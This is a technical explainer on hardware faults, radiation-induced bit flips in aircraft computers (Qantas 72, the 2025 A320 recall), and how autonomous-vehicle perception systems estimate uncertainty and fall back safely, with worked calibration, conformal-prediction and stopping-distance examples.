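Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware check whether the data have changed. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It repairs any single flipped bit in that group and detects any two. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, notes that such memory does not protect data in the processor's registers and caches. The GPU in NVIDIA's study protected its caches too, but faults in the calculating circuits still got through. If a circuit computes 28 instead of 20, the memory will store 28 with valid check bits.

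Lockstep processors detect faults by running the same instructions side by side and comparing the results. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error this way takes twice the computing hardware, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times as much. Doubling a small brake controller is affordable, but doubling the large processors that run neural networks adds much more cost, heat and power consumption. Lockstep also misses errors that affect all the processors in the same way, such as those caused by a corrupted input or a mistake in the program.

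Running a calculation twice on one processor avoids the extra hardware but takes twice as long. If a perception step takes 50 milliseconds, a car at 45 mph travels another metre during the repeat. The second run will usually expose an error caused by a particle strike, because the disturbance has passed, but a permanent fault can produce the same wrong answer both times unless the second run uses a different part of the chip.

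Programmers can also protect only the data that matter most. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, and if one copy changed, it restored that copy from the others. This triples the memory for those values and doesn't help if a value was already wrong when the software copied it. The software also counted the corruptions it found. Daniels doesn't know the totals but suspects upsets are quite common at cruising altitude.

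Range checks are the simplest protection, but they miss wrong values that fall within the allowed range. A rule that a distance must lie between 0 and 250 metres would reject −20 and 320 but accept 10 or 28, even if the true distance were different. Engineers can tighten the check by comparing each value with the previous one, since a pedestrian can't move eight metres between images, but a stricter rule will sometimes reject correct data.

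### Qantas Flight 72

An accident in 2008 showed how bad data can pass through several of these defences. On October 7, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units supply the flight control computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the ATSB, the unit's processor probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. The unit sent the false air data as valid, and the crew received no relevant fault message.

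The flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If the value from unit 1 or 2 strayed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled most bad data well, but not repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the false values began, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

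The unit's range checks, such as a 1,000-knot cap on groundspeed, worked as designed. No other check tested whether an output was reasonable, and Airbus's specification did not require one. The unit's manufacturer had estimated that its built-in tests would detect 93.5% of failures, but the manufacturer's analysis had not identified any failure that would produce frequent spikes, so the estimate did not cover this type of failure.

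The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. It judged software errors, hardware damage, the physical environment and electromagnetic interference to be unlikely or very unlikely triggers. It found too little evidence to estimate the likelihood of a particle strike. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, wrongly states that the ATSB considered a strike extremely unlikely.

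The evidence that a particle strike caused the fault is mixed. The unit's processor module had no error correction, which would have left it vulnerable to a strike. But neutron levels were normal that day, and investigators knew of only three such faults in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit. Random strikes would be unlikely to cause faults in the same unit twice unless it was unusually sensitive.

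A 2005 beam test did not settle the question. The manufacturer bombarded units of this model with billions of neutrons per square centimetre each second to reproduce years of exposure in a short time. The software in the one unit with the same type of processor module as the Qantas unit became corrupted after about a minute. Newer modules with error correction also malfunctioned, most often by shutting down. None of the units produced data spikes, but the manufacturer tested the older module only once, with neutrons near the low end of the high-energy range.

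An expert told the ATSB that the best approach was to test the affected units in a beam with a broader range of energies. The two manufacturers did not think this worthwhile, partly because frequent shutdowns could prevent a rarer fault from appearing. Airbus instead redesigned how the flight control computers process angle of attack, a remedy that did not require knowing the trigger.

### JetBlue Flight 1230 and the A320 recall

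On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down unexpectedly while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

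The A320's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, reports that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice adds that the pitch-down probably happened as control switched between ELACs. JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified one of them, ELAC 2, as the cause.

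On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, described a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. The European order required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The usual remedy was to go back to the previous software, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only a quick update from the cockpit, according to Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*. By December 1, Airbus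 had fewer than 100 left to modify. Disruption was still considerable, and in Australia Jetstar cancelled around 90 flights, as ANSTO's *When solar radiation grounds our planes* reports.

Space-weather experts doubted that the Sun was responsible. SIDC found that no solar particle storm was under way in late October and considered a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system, more likely. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, agreed in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, a Space.com article, and called solar radiation levels that day unremarkable. Airlines could try to avoid solar storms by watching forecasts, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so every flight with the vulnerable software carried some risk.

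Solar storms can still raise the rate of memory errors. On November 11, while the L104 software was still in service, a storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. SIDC cites an estimate of around 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of unprotected memory would have an error about every 17 hours.

The case for a particle strike of either kind depends on ruling out every other cause. According to SIDC, Airbus did this by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical trace, so investigators may never find direct proof.

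The NTSB's preliminary report does not mention radiation. It states that an assessment by Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". This is compatible with a particle strike, since a particle could have flipped the bit and a weakness in L104 could have let the error reach the elevators. Such a weakness also explains why one incident led to a recall of thousands of aircraft, since every aircraft running L104 had it. Going back to L103+ did not reduce the radiation, so Airbus and the regulators must have judged that the older software could tolerate it.

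The investigation was still open in August 2026, according to the incident's record on NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the agency's files. Daniels, writing in May, found no public explanation of what was wrong with L104. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software lacked safeguards such as triple copies of critical data.

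## Can a perception system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A perception network can make mistakes even when every chip works and every stored number is intact. It may label a wet bin bag as a pedestrian, or detect nothing where someone is standing. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report, such as "pedestrian, 90%". A car could slow down or switch to another sensor in time if mistakes reliably came with low scores. But the network computes the label and the score from the same image with the same weights, so a wrong label can easily have a high score. Engineers therefore have to measure how closely the scores match the detector's actual accuracy in different conditions.

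### Noise and missing knowledge

A dark shape a few pixels tall in a camera image could be a person or a post. The image doesn't have enough detail to show which, and more training would not change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy or ambiguous data. A closer look or a different sensor can reduce it.

If the image is sharp but shows a person in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. More varied training examples would reduce it, but a better camera would not. The two kinds of uncertainty may also need different responses on the road. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, give the example of a blurred road sign and a type of sign the system has never encountered.

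Errors caused by noise are easier to estimate than errors caused by unfamiliar conditions, because the effects of noise show up in the training data. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that locates points on a runway in camera images so that an aircraft can calculate its position. The Airbus-led team left the network unchanged and added a component that predicts the likely error at each point, expressed as an ellipse that should contain the true point 95% of the time. This component learns from the network's errors on training images, including images with blurred and hidden points. It cannot learn from conditions missing from those images, so the paper describes the estimates as specific to conditions like those in training.

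A landing system can use uncertainty estimates to reject bad points. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation that rejects a measurement if it disagrees with the others by more than its uncertainty allows. The check rejects good points if the stated uncertainty is too small and accepts bad ones if it is too large.

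### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 detections with a confidence of 90%, 180 should be correct. If only 150 (75%) are correct in heavy rain, the detector's confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

To get one figure for a whole test, engineers sort the detections into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the detections. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

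ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and n is the total. If the test also includes 300 detections at 60% confidence and 180 of them are correct, the second bin has no gap. The ECE is then 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 0 = 6 points.

This average can hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose the 90% bin contains the 200 detections in heavy rain and another 600 in dry weather, of which 570 are correct. Then 720 of the 800 detections are correct, or 90%, so the bin has no gap even though the detector is badly overconfident in the rain.

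The ECE also ignores objects that the detector missed. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for detectors that compares confidence with the share of reported objects that are real. A pedestrian the detector missed has no confidence score, so engineers need to measure the miss rate separately.

### Ways to improve the estimates

The cheapest remedy is temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw score z, which can be any number, and then converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion:

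confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

If z is 2.2, the confidence is 90% with T = 1 and 75% with T = 2, which is the correction needed in the rain example. Engineers choose T by running the trained network on labelled images kept out of training and finding the value that best fits the outcomes. On the vehicle, the method adds only one division per score. However, the same T applies to every image, so a value that suits heavy rain makes the detector underconfident on dry days, and a value that suits dry days leaves it overconfident in the rain.

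Deep ensembles can estimate uncertainty for each image. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and run all of them on every image. Suppose five networks score a shape as a pedestrian at 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. The average is 0.60, and the close agreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10 also average 0.60, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a shape. However, networks trained on the same data can have the same gap in what they learned and agree on the wrong answer, much as identical hardware channels can fail together.

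Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and measure how much the results vary. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), engineers can add the method to an existing network, but its uncertainty estimates depend on the dropout rate, and it often needs more runs than more sophisticated methods.

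Repeated runs take a lot of computing power and time on a vehicle. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which compares methods on the same tasks, lists about 23 billion operations for a single classifier, 93 billion for an ensemble (four times as many) and 233 billion for Monte Carlo dropout (ten times as many). If a detector takes 50 milliseconds per image, ten runs in a row take half a second, and a car at 45 mph covers ten metres in that time. An ensemble can run on several processors at once, but the car then has to power and cool them all. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation, though suitable for testing and for systems with low safety integrity levels.

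In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz looked for a substitute for a full ensemble that needs less computation. Their detector searches an image with a set of learned starting points. They gave it several sets at once and kept the sets from influencing one another, so a single run produced several complete answers. Combined with dropout, this beat a full ensemble on several measures with a fraction of the computation. Other methods are still slow. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports uncertainty estimates for the position and size of objects that were, on average, about 6 to 11 times higher for false detections than for true ones. With a large detector on one graphics processor, the method handled five images per second, or one for every four metres travelled at 45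 mph.

Evidential learning needs only one run of the network. The network outputs an amount of evidence that an object is, say, a pedestrian and an amount of evidence that it isn't, rather than a single score. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) adds one to each amount. The confidence is the total for divided by the sum of both totals, and the uncertainty is 2 divided by that sum. With 8 units of evidence for and none against, the totals are 9 and 1, which gives a confidence of 90% and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 89 for and 9 against, the confidence is still 90%, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. With no evidence either way, the confidence is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

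During training, a penalty discourages evidence for wrong answers, so the network should learn to produce little evidence when an image contains little useful information. The penalty applies only to training images, so experiments are needed to show whether the network behaves the same way on unfamiliar ones.

### Tests with bad weather, damaged data and a new city

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues published *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which compared several of these methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration generally worsened as the difference grew. Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit, and ensembles held up best. Recent papers still cite both findings, as Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues do for the first and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) does for the second. Graded distortions are still a common test. *Do Not Train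 Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses them to show that a new training method had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion.

The 2019 study was about classifiers, which assign a label to a whole input. A driving system also has to find each object, and this changes which methods work. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They used 40% of the validation data to adjust the confidence scores and the rest for testing. They also tested the detectors on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three strengths.

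The table gives the average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections, in percentage points. Isotonic regression (third row) replaces each score with the success rate observed at similar scores. The method in the last row also measures how closely an object's internal representation resembles those of correctly detected objects in training, and lowers the confidence when the resemblance is weak. All three methods use separate settings for each type of object.

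| | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with resemblance | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption more than doubled the error of the best methods. Separate isotonic regressions still removed over 40% of the detector's error on corrupted data, although Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard adjustments end up close to the unadjusted detector. Their description does fit a single temperature for all objects, which left the camera detector with a gap of 12.3 points. Their own resemblance measure improved the isotonic result by only about 0.2 points. It helped more when they trained and adjusted the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, cutting the gap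 from 5.1 points to 3.6.

On normal camera data, an ensemble of six networks had a gap of 9.1 points, slightly worse than the unadjusted detector's, and it also found objects less accurately. Each network produces its own boxes, and the software that merged them often combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result for classifiers, but engineers cannot assume that result applies to a crowded street.

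Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues tested their evidential detector in harsher conditions. They trained it and an ordinary version on 6,481 images from the KITTI driving dataset, then tested both on 1,000 other KITTI images, on nuScenes, and on MUSES, which contains severe weather. On a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the evidential detector scored 86 on KITTI, 17 on nuScenes and under 7 on MUSES. The ordinary version scored 91, 18 and 6.

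The ordinary detector's ECE rose from 3.4 points on KITTI to 15.4 on MUSES and 18.8 on nuScenes. The evidential detector's ECE never exceeded 0.5 points, and it was 0.1 on MUSES, where the detector had nearly stopped working. A detector can achieve a low ECE by giving low scores to its many doubtful boxes, and good calibration does not help with the objects it misses. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues treat the low ECE only as supporting evidence, because their method tends to be underconfident, which lowers the ECE, and because they did not adjust the ordinary detector's scores.

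The evidential detector's estimates of location uncertainty are more convincing. On KITTI, a misplaced box had a higher uncertainty than a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the ordinary detector. On MUSES, the figures were 98% and 83%. The estimates could therefore distinguish correct boxes from misplaced ones even in weather that severely reduced the detector's overall accuracy.

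### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees that its estimates will be right. Split conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, under one assumption. Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute a score for each, here the absolute difference between the estimated and true distance. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where

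k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For each new pedestrian, the system reports its estimate plus or minus q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes an interval from 18.2 to 21.8 metres.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. When ranked with the 99 calibration errors, the new pedestrian's unknown error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In exactly those cases, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, and the interval contains the true distance. In general, this probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding up ensures that it is at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise it.

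This argument requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of its errors, so a poor network has the same guarantee but wider intervals. A very small calibration set can make the intervals useless. With eight examples, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so only an unlimited interval would satisfy the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 examples and over driving conditions. An unusually easy set produces intervals that are too narrow, and the true coverage for any one set typically differs from 90% by about three points. If 90% of driving is in dry weather with 94% coverage, and the rest is in rain with 54% coverage, the overall figure is still 90%.

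Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply the method to aircraft by enlarging the box around a detected runway until it meets a chosen error rate. An enlarged box is no help if the detector did not find the object at all. A related method, conformal risk control, deals with missed objects by choosing how much confidence a detector needs before it reports something. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set the highest confidence threshold that satisfies

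(n / (n + 1)) × average share of objects missed + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in an average calibration image.

### Why the guarantee fails in new conditions

Taylor and colleagues also tested a case where the exchangeability assumption fails. They set an existing camera detector's threshold on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, with a 20% limit on missed objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. A night image is not exchangeable with daytime ones because it is more likely to rank among the worst. Adding more daytime images would make the threshold more precise for daytime but would not correct it for night.

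They restored the limit by setting a separate threshold for each combination of weather and time of day, but at night this produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. On DAWN, a smaller set of images with fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share of missed objects below 20% in every condition, with only about 2 to 6 false alarms per image. To use separate thresholds, a car has to identify the weather, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

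Sensor ageing breaks the assumption more gradually. As a light detector loses sensitivity, its errors grow until they tend to be larger than those in the calibration set, and it may not be obvious when the guarantee stopped holding. A new city can bring unfamiliar vehicles, signs and road layouts all at once. Even on familiar roads, consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 99 frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 99 from separate drives.

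Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust to such changes by checking results as they arrive. After each prediction, the system updates its working error rate:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and over a long period the share of misses settles near 10%, however the conditions change.

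That guarantee is weaker than the original because it applies only over the long run. A car could exceed the error limit throughout a ten-minute storm and make up for it with unnecessarily wide intervals afterwards. The system also has to learn the true answers while it operates. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a study of robot navigation, rejects the approach for this reason, since people would have to label the correct paths. A car can check an estimated distance a second later, when it is closer to the object, but it has no such check for a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detected.

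Another option is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. Taylor and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee includes a penalty for the difference between old and new conditions, and that nobody knows the size of this penalty in practice.

### Unusual inputs and dangerous inputs

All these estimates are less dependable on inputs unlike the data a model was trained on, so engineers also try to detect these "out-of-distribution" inputs directly. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two main ways inputs change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when a system trained by day operates at night. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, for instance because a new kind of road sign appears.

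Some detectors of unusual inputs measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples, or estimate how common similar examples were in training. Others use a network that has learned to compress and rebuild training images, and treat an image as unfamiliar if the network rebuilds it poorly. The review cites a comparison in which no method was best for every dataset and model. The best overall was one of the simplest, which treats an input as unusual when the model's highest confidence score is low.

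SafeML, a method from the University of Hull and its collaborators, statistically compares the distribution of a model's inputs with that of its training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check a traffic-sign classifier in a simulated convoy of vehicles. For each colour channel, the software calculates the Wasserstein distance between the input and the training data. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one set of values would have to shift to match the other. If every pixel in an image became ten brightness levels darker, for example, the distance between the original and darkened images would be ten.

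The software then draws repeated random samples and calculates how often they lie at least as far from the training data as the new input. This proportion is the p-value, and a small one means the input is unusual. A probabilistic model combines this result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor data. If the input looks too unusual, the vehicle stops relying on the recognised sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

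The paper gives inconsistent rules for flagging an image. Its formula flags an image if any of the three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less, but the text at one point requires all three to deviate. If the channels were independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images and the second about one in a million. If the check compares only the distribution of colour values, it would also miss changes that only rearrange an image's pixels, because they leave that distribution unchanged.

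A more basic difficulty is that a monitor that flags unusual inputs can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured both problems with a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. A monitor flagged any image whose brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges or entropy (roughly, the variety of its pixel values) was extreme compared with the training data. They then repeated the test on images corrupted in several ways. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of all images.

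| Test images | Detector wrong | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Slight random noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 |

With slight noise, the monitor caught every error, but only because it flagged nearly every image, about two-thirds of which the detector had handled correctly. The frosted blur caused more errors than the noise or the fog, but the monitor missed most of them because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor checked.

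Dario and colleagues also tried a monitor that checks for errors by comparing the values in the detector's last layer with those from correct detections. On uncorrupted images, it caught about as many errors as the first monitor (4.0%) and rejected far fewer correct images (6.6%). But it performed badly on corrupted images, catching only about an eighth of the errors under slight noise. A third monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the intended range of positions and angles. Together, the three caught nearly half of the errors on uncorrupted images but also rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many correct images for safety-critical use. The consequences of a rejection depend on what the vehicle does next, such as switching to another sensor or stopping.

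### What the standards ask for

Two international documents call for road vehicle makers to provide evidence about these limits. ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by insufficient performance, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that turn a weakness in a sensor or algorithm into dangerous behaviour. They test the known hazardous scenarios and use wider road testing and simulation to argue that few unknown ones remain. They keep watching for new ones after release.

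Darkness is a triggering condition in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, and the miss rate of 28% to 36% is the kind of evidence the standard calls for. A developer with such a result could improve the detector, add a sensor that works in the dark, or exclude night driving from the operational design domain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for each AI component from those of the vehicle, show that the training and test data suit the intended conditions, and support their safety argument with evidence from testing and operation.

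Neither document sets a maximum calibration error or requires a particular method for estimating uncertainty, so developers have to justify their own choices. An ECE of 2 points on mixed weather would be weak evidence for a car that operates in heavy rain, because the gap between confidence and accuracy in heavy rain could still be 15 points. Results for each condition in the operational design domain, with the number of images tested, would be more useful. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements for detectors of unusual inputs, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given detection rate, instead of requiring them to be "robust".

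Checking the training data against the operational design domain can also uncover problems early. When Dario and colleagues checked their runway dataset, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) were within the domain, and they removed the rest before training.

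## What should the system do when it detects a fault or high uncertainty?

A warning helps only if the vehicle can do something safer than continue and has enough time to do it. Engineers use a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates and can trigger a fallback, such as braking or switching to a simpler controller. They must choose the fallback and decide how early to trigger it without interrupting too many vehicles that are working properly.

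### The Simplex architecture

Many fallback designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify drives the vehicle, while a much simpler one that they can verify stands by. A switch monitors the vehicle and gives control to the simple controller when it nears an unsafe state. The safety argument then depends on the simple controller and the switch.

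The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the simple controller can only brake and needs 22.8 metres to stop a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). If the switch waits until an obstacle is 20 metres away, the car will hit it even if the simple controller works perfectly. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the switch has to act while the obstacle is at least 24.3 metres away.

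Simplex originally dealt with faulty control, but its switch cannot react to an obstacle that the car has not detected. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a later version that adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector. This detector groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no learned model. Engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. When the car's learned detector misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer stops the car.

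The geometric detector has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for something harmless in the next lane. The learned system has this information, but Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using it because it can't be verified. They set out conditions under which the safety layer could use it and still guarantee that the car will not hit an obstacle if the learned system's only mistake is missing that obstacle.

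The safety layer may use lane detection because the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not feed each other, so the lane information is still correct if only the obstacle detector fails. The safety layer must not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector. If a program that cleans up the sensor data erased a pedestrian, for example, both the learned detector and its backup could miss her. Bansal and colleagues also exclude anything computed from the obstacle detector's results, such as a planned path, because using it would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

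The price is a higher risk when the lane and obstacle detectors fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error makes the car's plan dangerous, f₂ the same for the missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous plan is then

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

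If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.4, these come to 60%, 20% and 36%.

Such double failures may be fairly common. The two detectors are independent in that neither uses the other's output, but they share sensors, and snow that hides the lane markings can also hide a person. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is true, but a lane error that Perception Simplex would have handled by braking could now lead the safety layer to discard an obstacle directly ahead.

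Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the safety layer to the learned planner. When a plan violates a limit, the safety layer can report which one and request a new plan instead of braking immediately. It accepts the new plan if that plan passes the check, and brakes otherwise. Replanning must finish while there is still time to brake.

### What the tests showed

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with an obstacle beside the lane.

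| | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the safety layer had lane information, it usually eased off the accelerator for the obstacle beside the lane instead of braking hard. When the obstacle was in the lane, both safety designs stopped the car, and it never finished the route. The team tested replanning in another simulator, where the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs (74%) because the planner sometimes began changing lanes early enough.

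These tests were small and run in easy conditions. The first simulator had clear daylight, no traffic and sensors that always worked, and no test combined both directions of communication. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues point out that it also holds for obstacles moving away, such as traffic ahead on a motorway, but it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the Tempe crash.

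### How error and delay become a stopping margin

The distance a car needs to stop depends on its speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, the deceleration a and the possible error e in the obstacle's estimated position:

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

At 15 m/s, the car travels 3 metres during a 0.2-second delay before the brakes act, then 18.75 metres while braking at 6 m/s². Adding a position error of 1 metre brings the distance it needs to about 22.8 metres. In heavy rain, braking might fall to 4 m/s² and the error might grow to 3 metres, in which case the car needs about 34.1 metres. Most of the increase comes from the weaker braking, and the larger error adds 2 metres.

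If the car can reliably detect obstacles only up to 22.8 metres away, it has to slow to 11.8 m/s (26 mph). The system can use an uncertainty estimate to make driving decisions like this one, provided the estimate is trustworthy in the rain.

The formula also limits the speed of a car that relies on the geometric lidar detector. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector is certain to find a one-metre-high obstacle from 45 metres away, but a half-metre-high obstacle from only 20 metres. With the dry-road figures, the car could travel at up to 21.8 m/s (49 mph) if it only had to stop for the taller obstacle, and 13.9 m/s (31 mph) if it also had to stop for the shorter one.

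A system's response delay includes the time between measurements. The simulated lidar in the Synergistic Simplex tests took two measurements a second, so an obstacle could go unmeasured for half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking would have added 15 metres to the distance travelled at the same speed.

Ranjbar and colleagues consider a related choice between a small neural network on the vehicle and a larger one on a remote server, which is more accurate but slower. Suppose the small network has a delay of 0.05 seconds and an error of 3 metres, and the large one 0.3 seconds and 1 metre. At 15 m/s, the distance travelled during the delay plus the error comes to 3.75 metres with the small network and 5.5 with the large one. At 5 m/s, the large network is better, at 2.5 metres against 3.25. Their controller acts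 on the small network's estimate and corrects the vehicle's course when the more accurate one arrives.

### Reachable sets

A stopping distance only accounts for braking in a straight line. To check steering and speed together over many time steps, engineers calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in, given limits on estimation errors and outside disturbances. If the whole set stays within the safe region, the vehicle will too.

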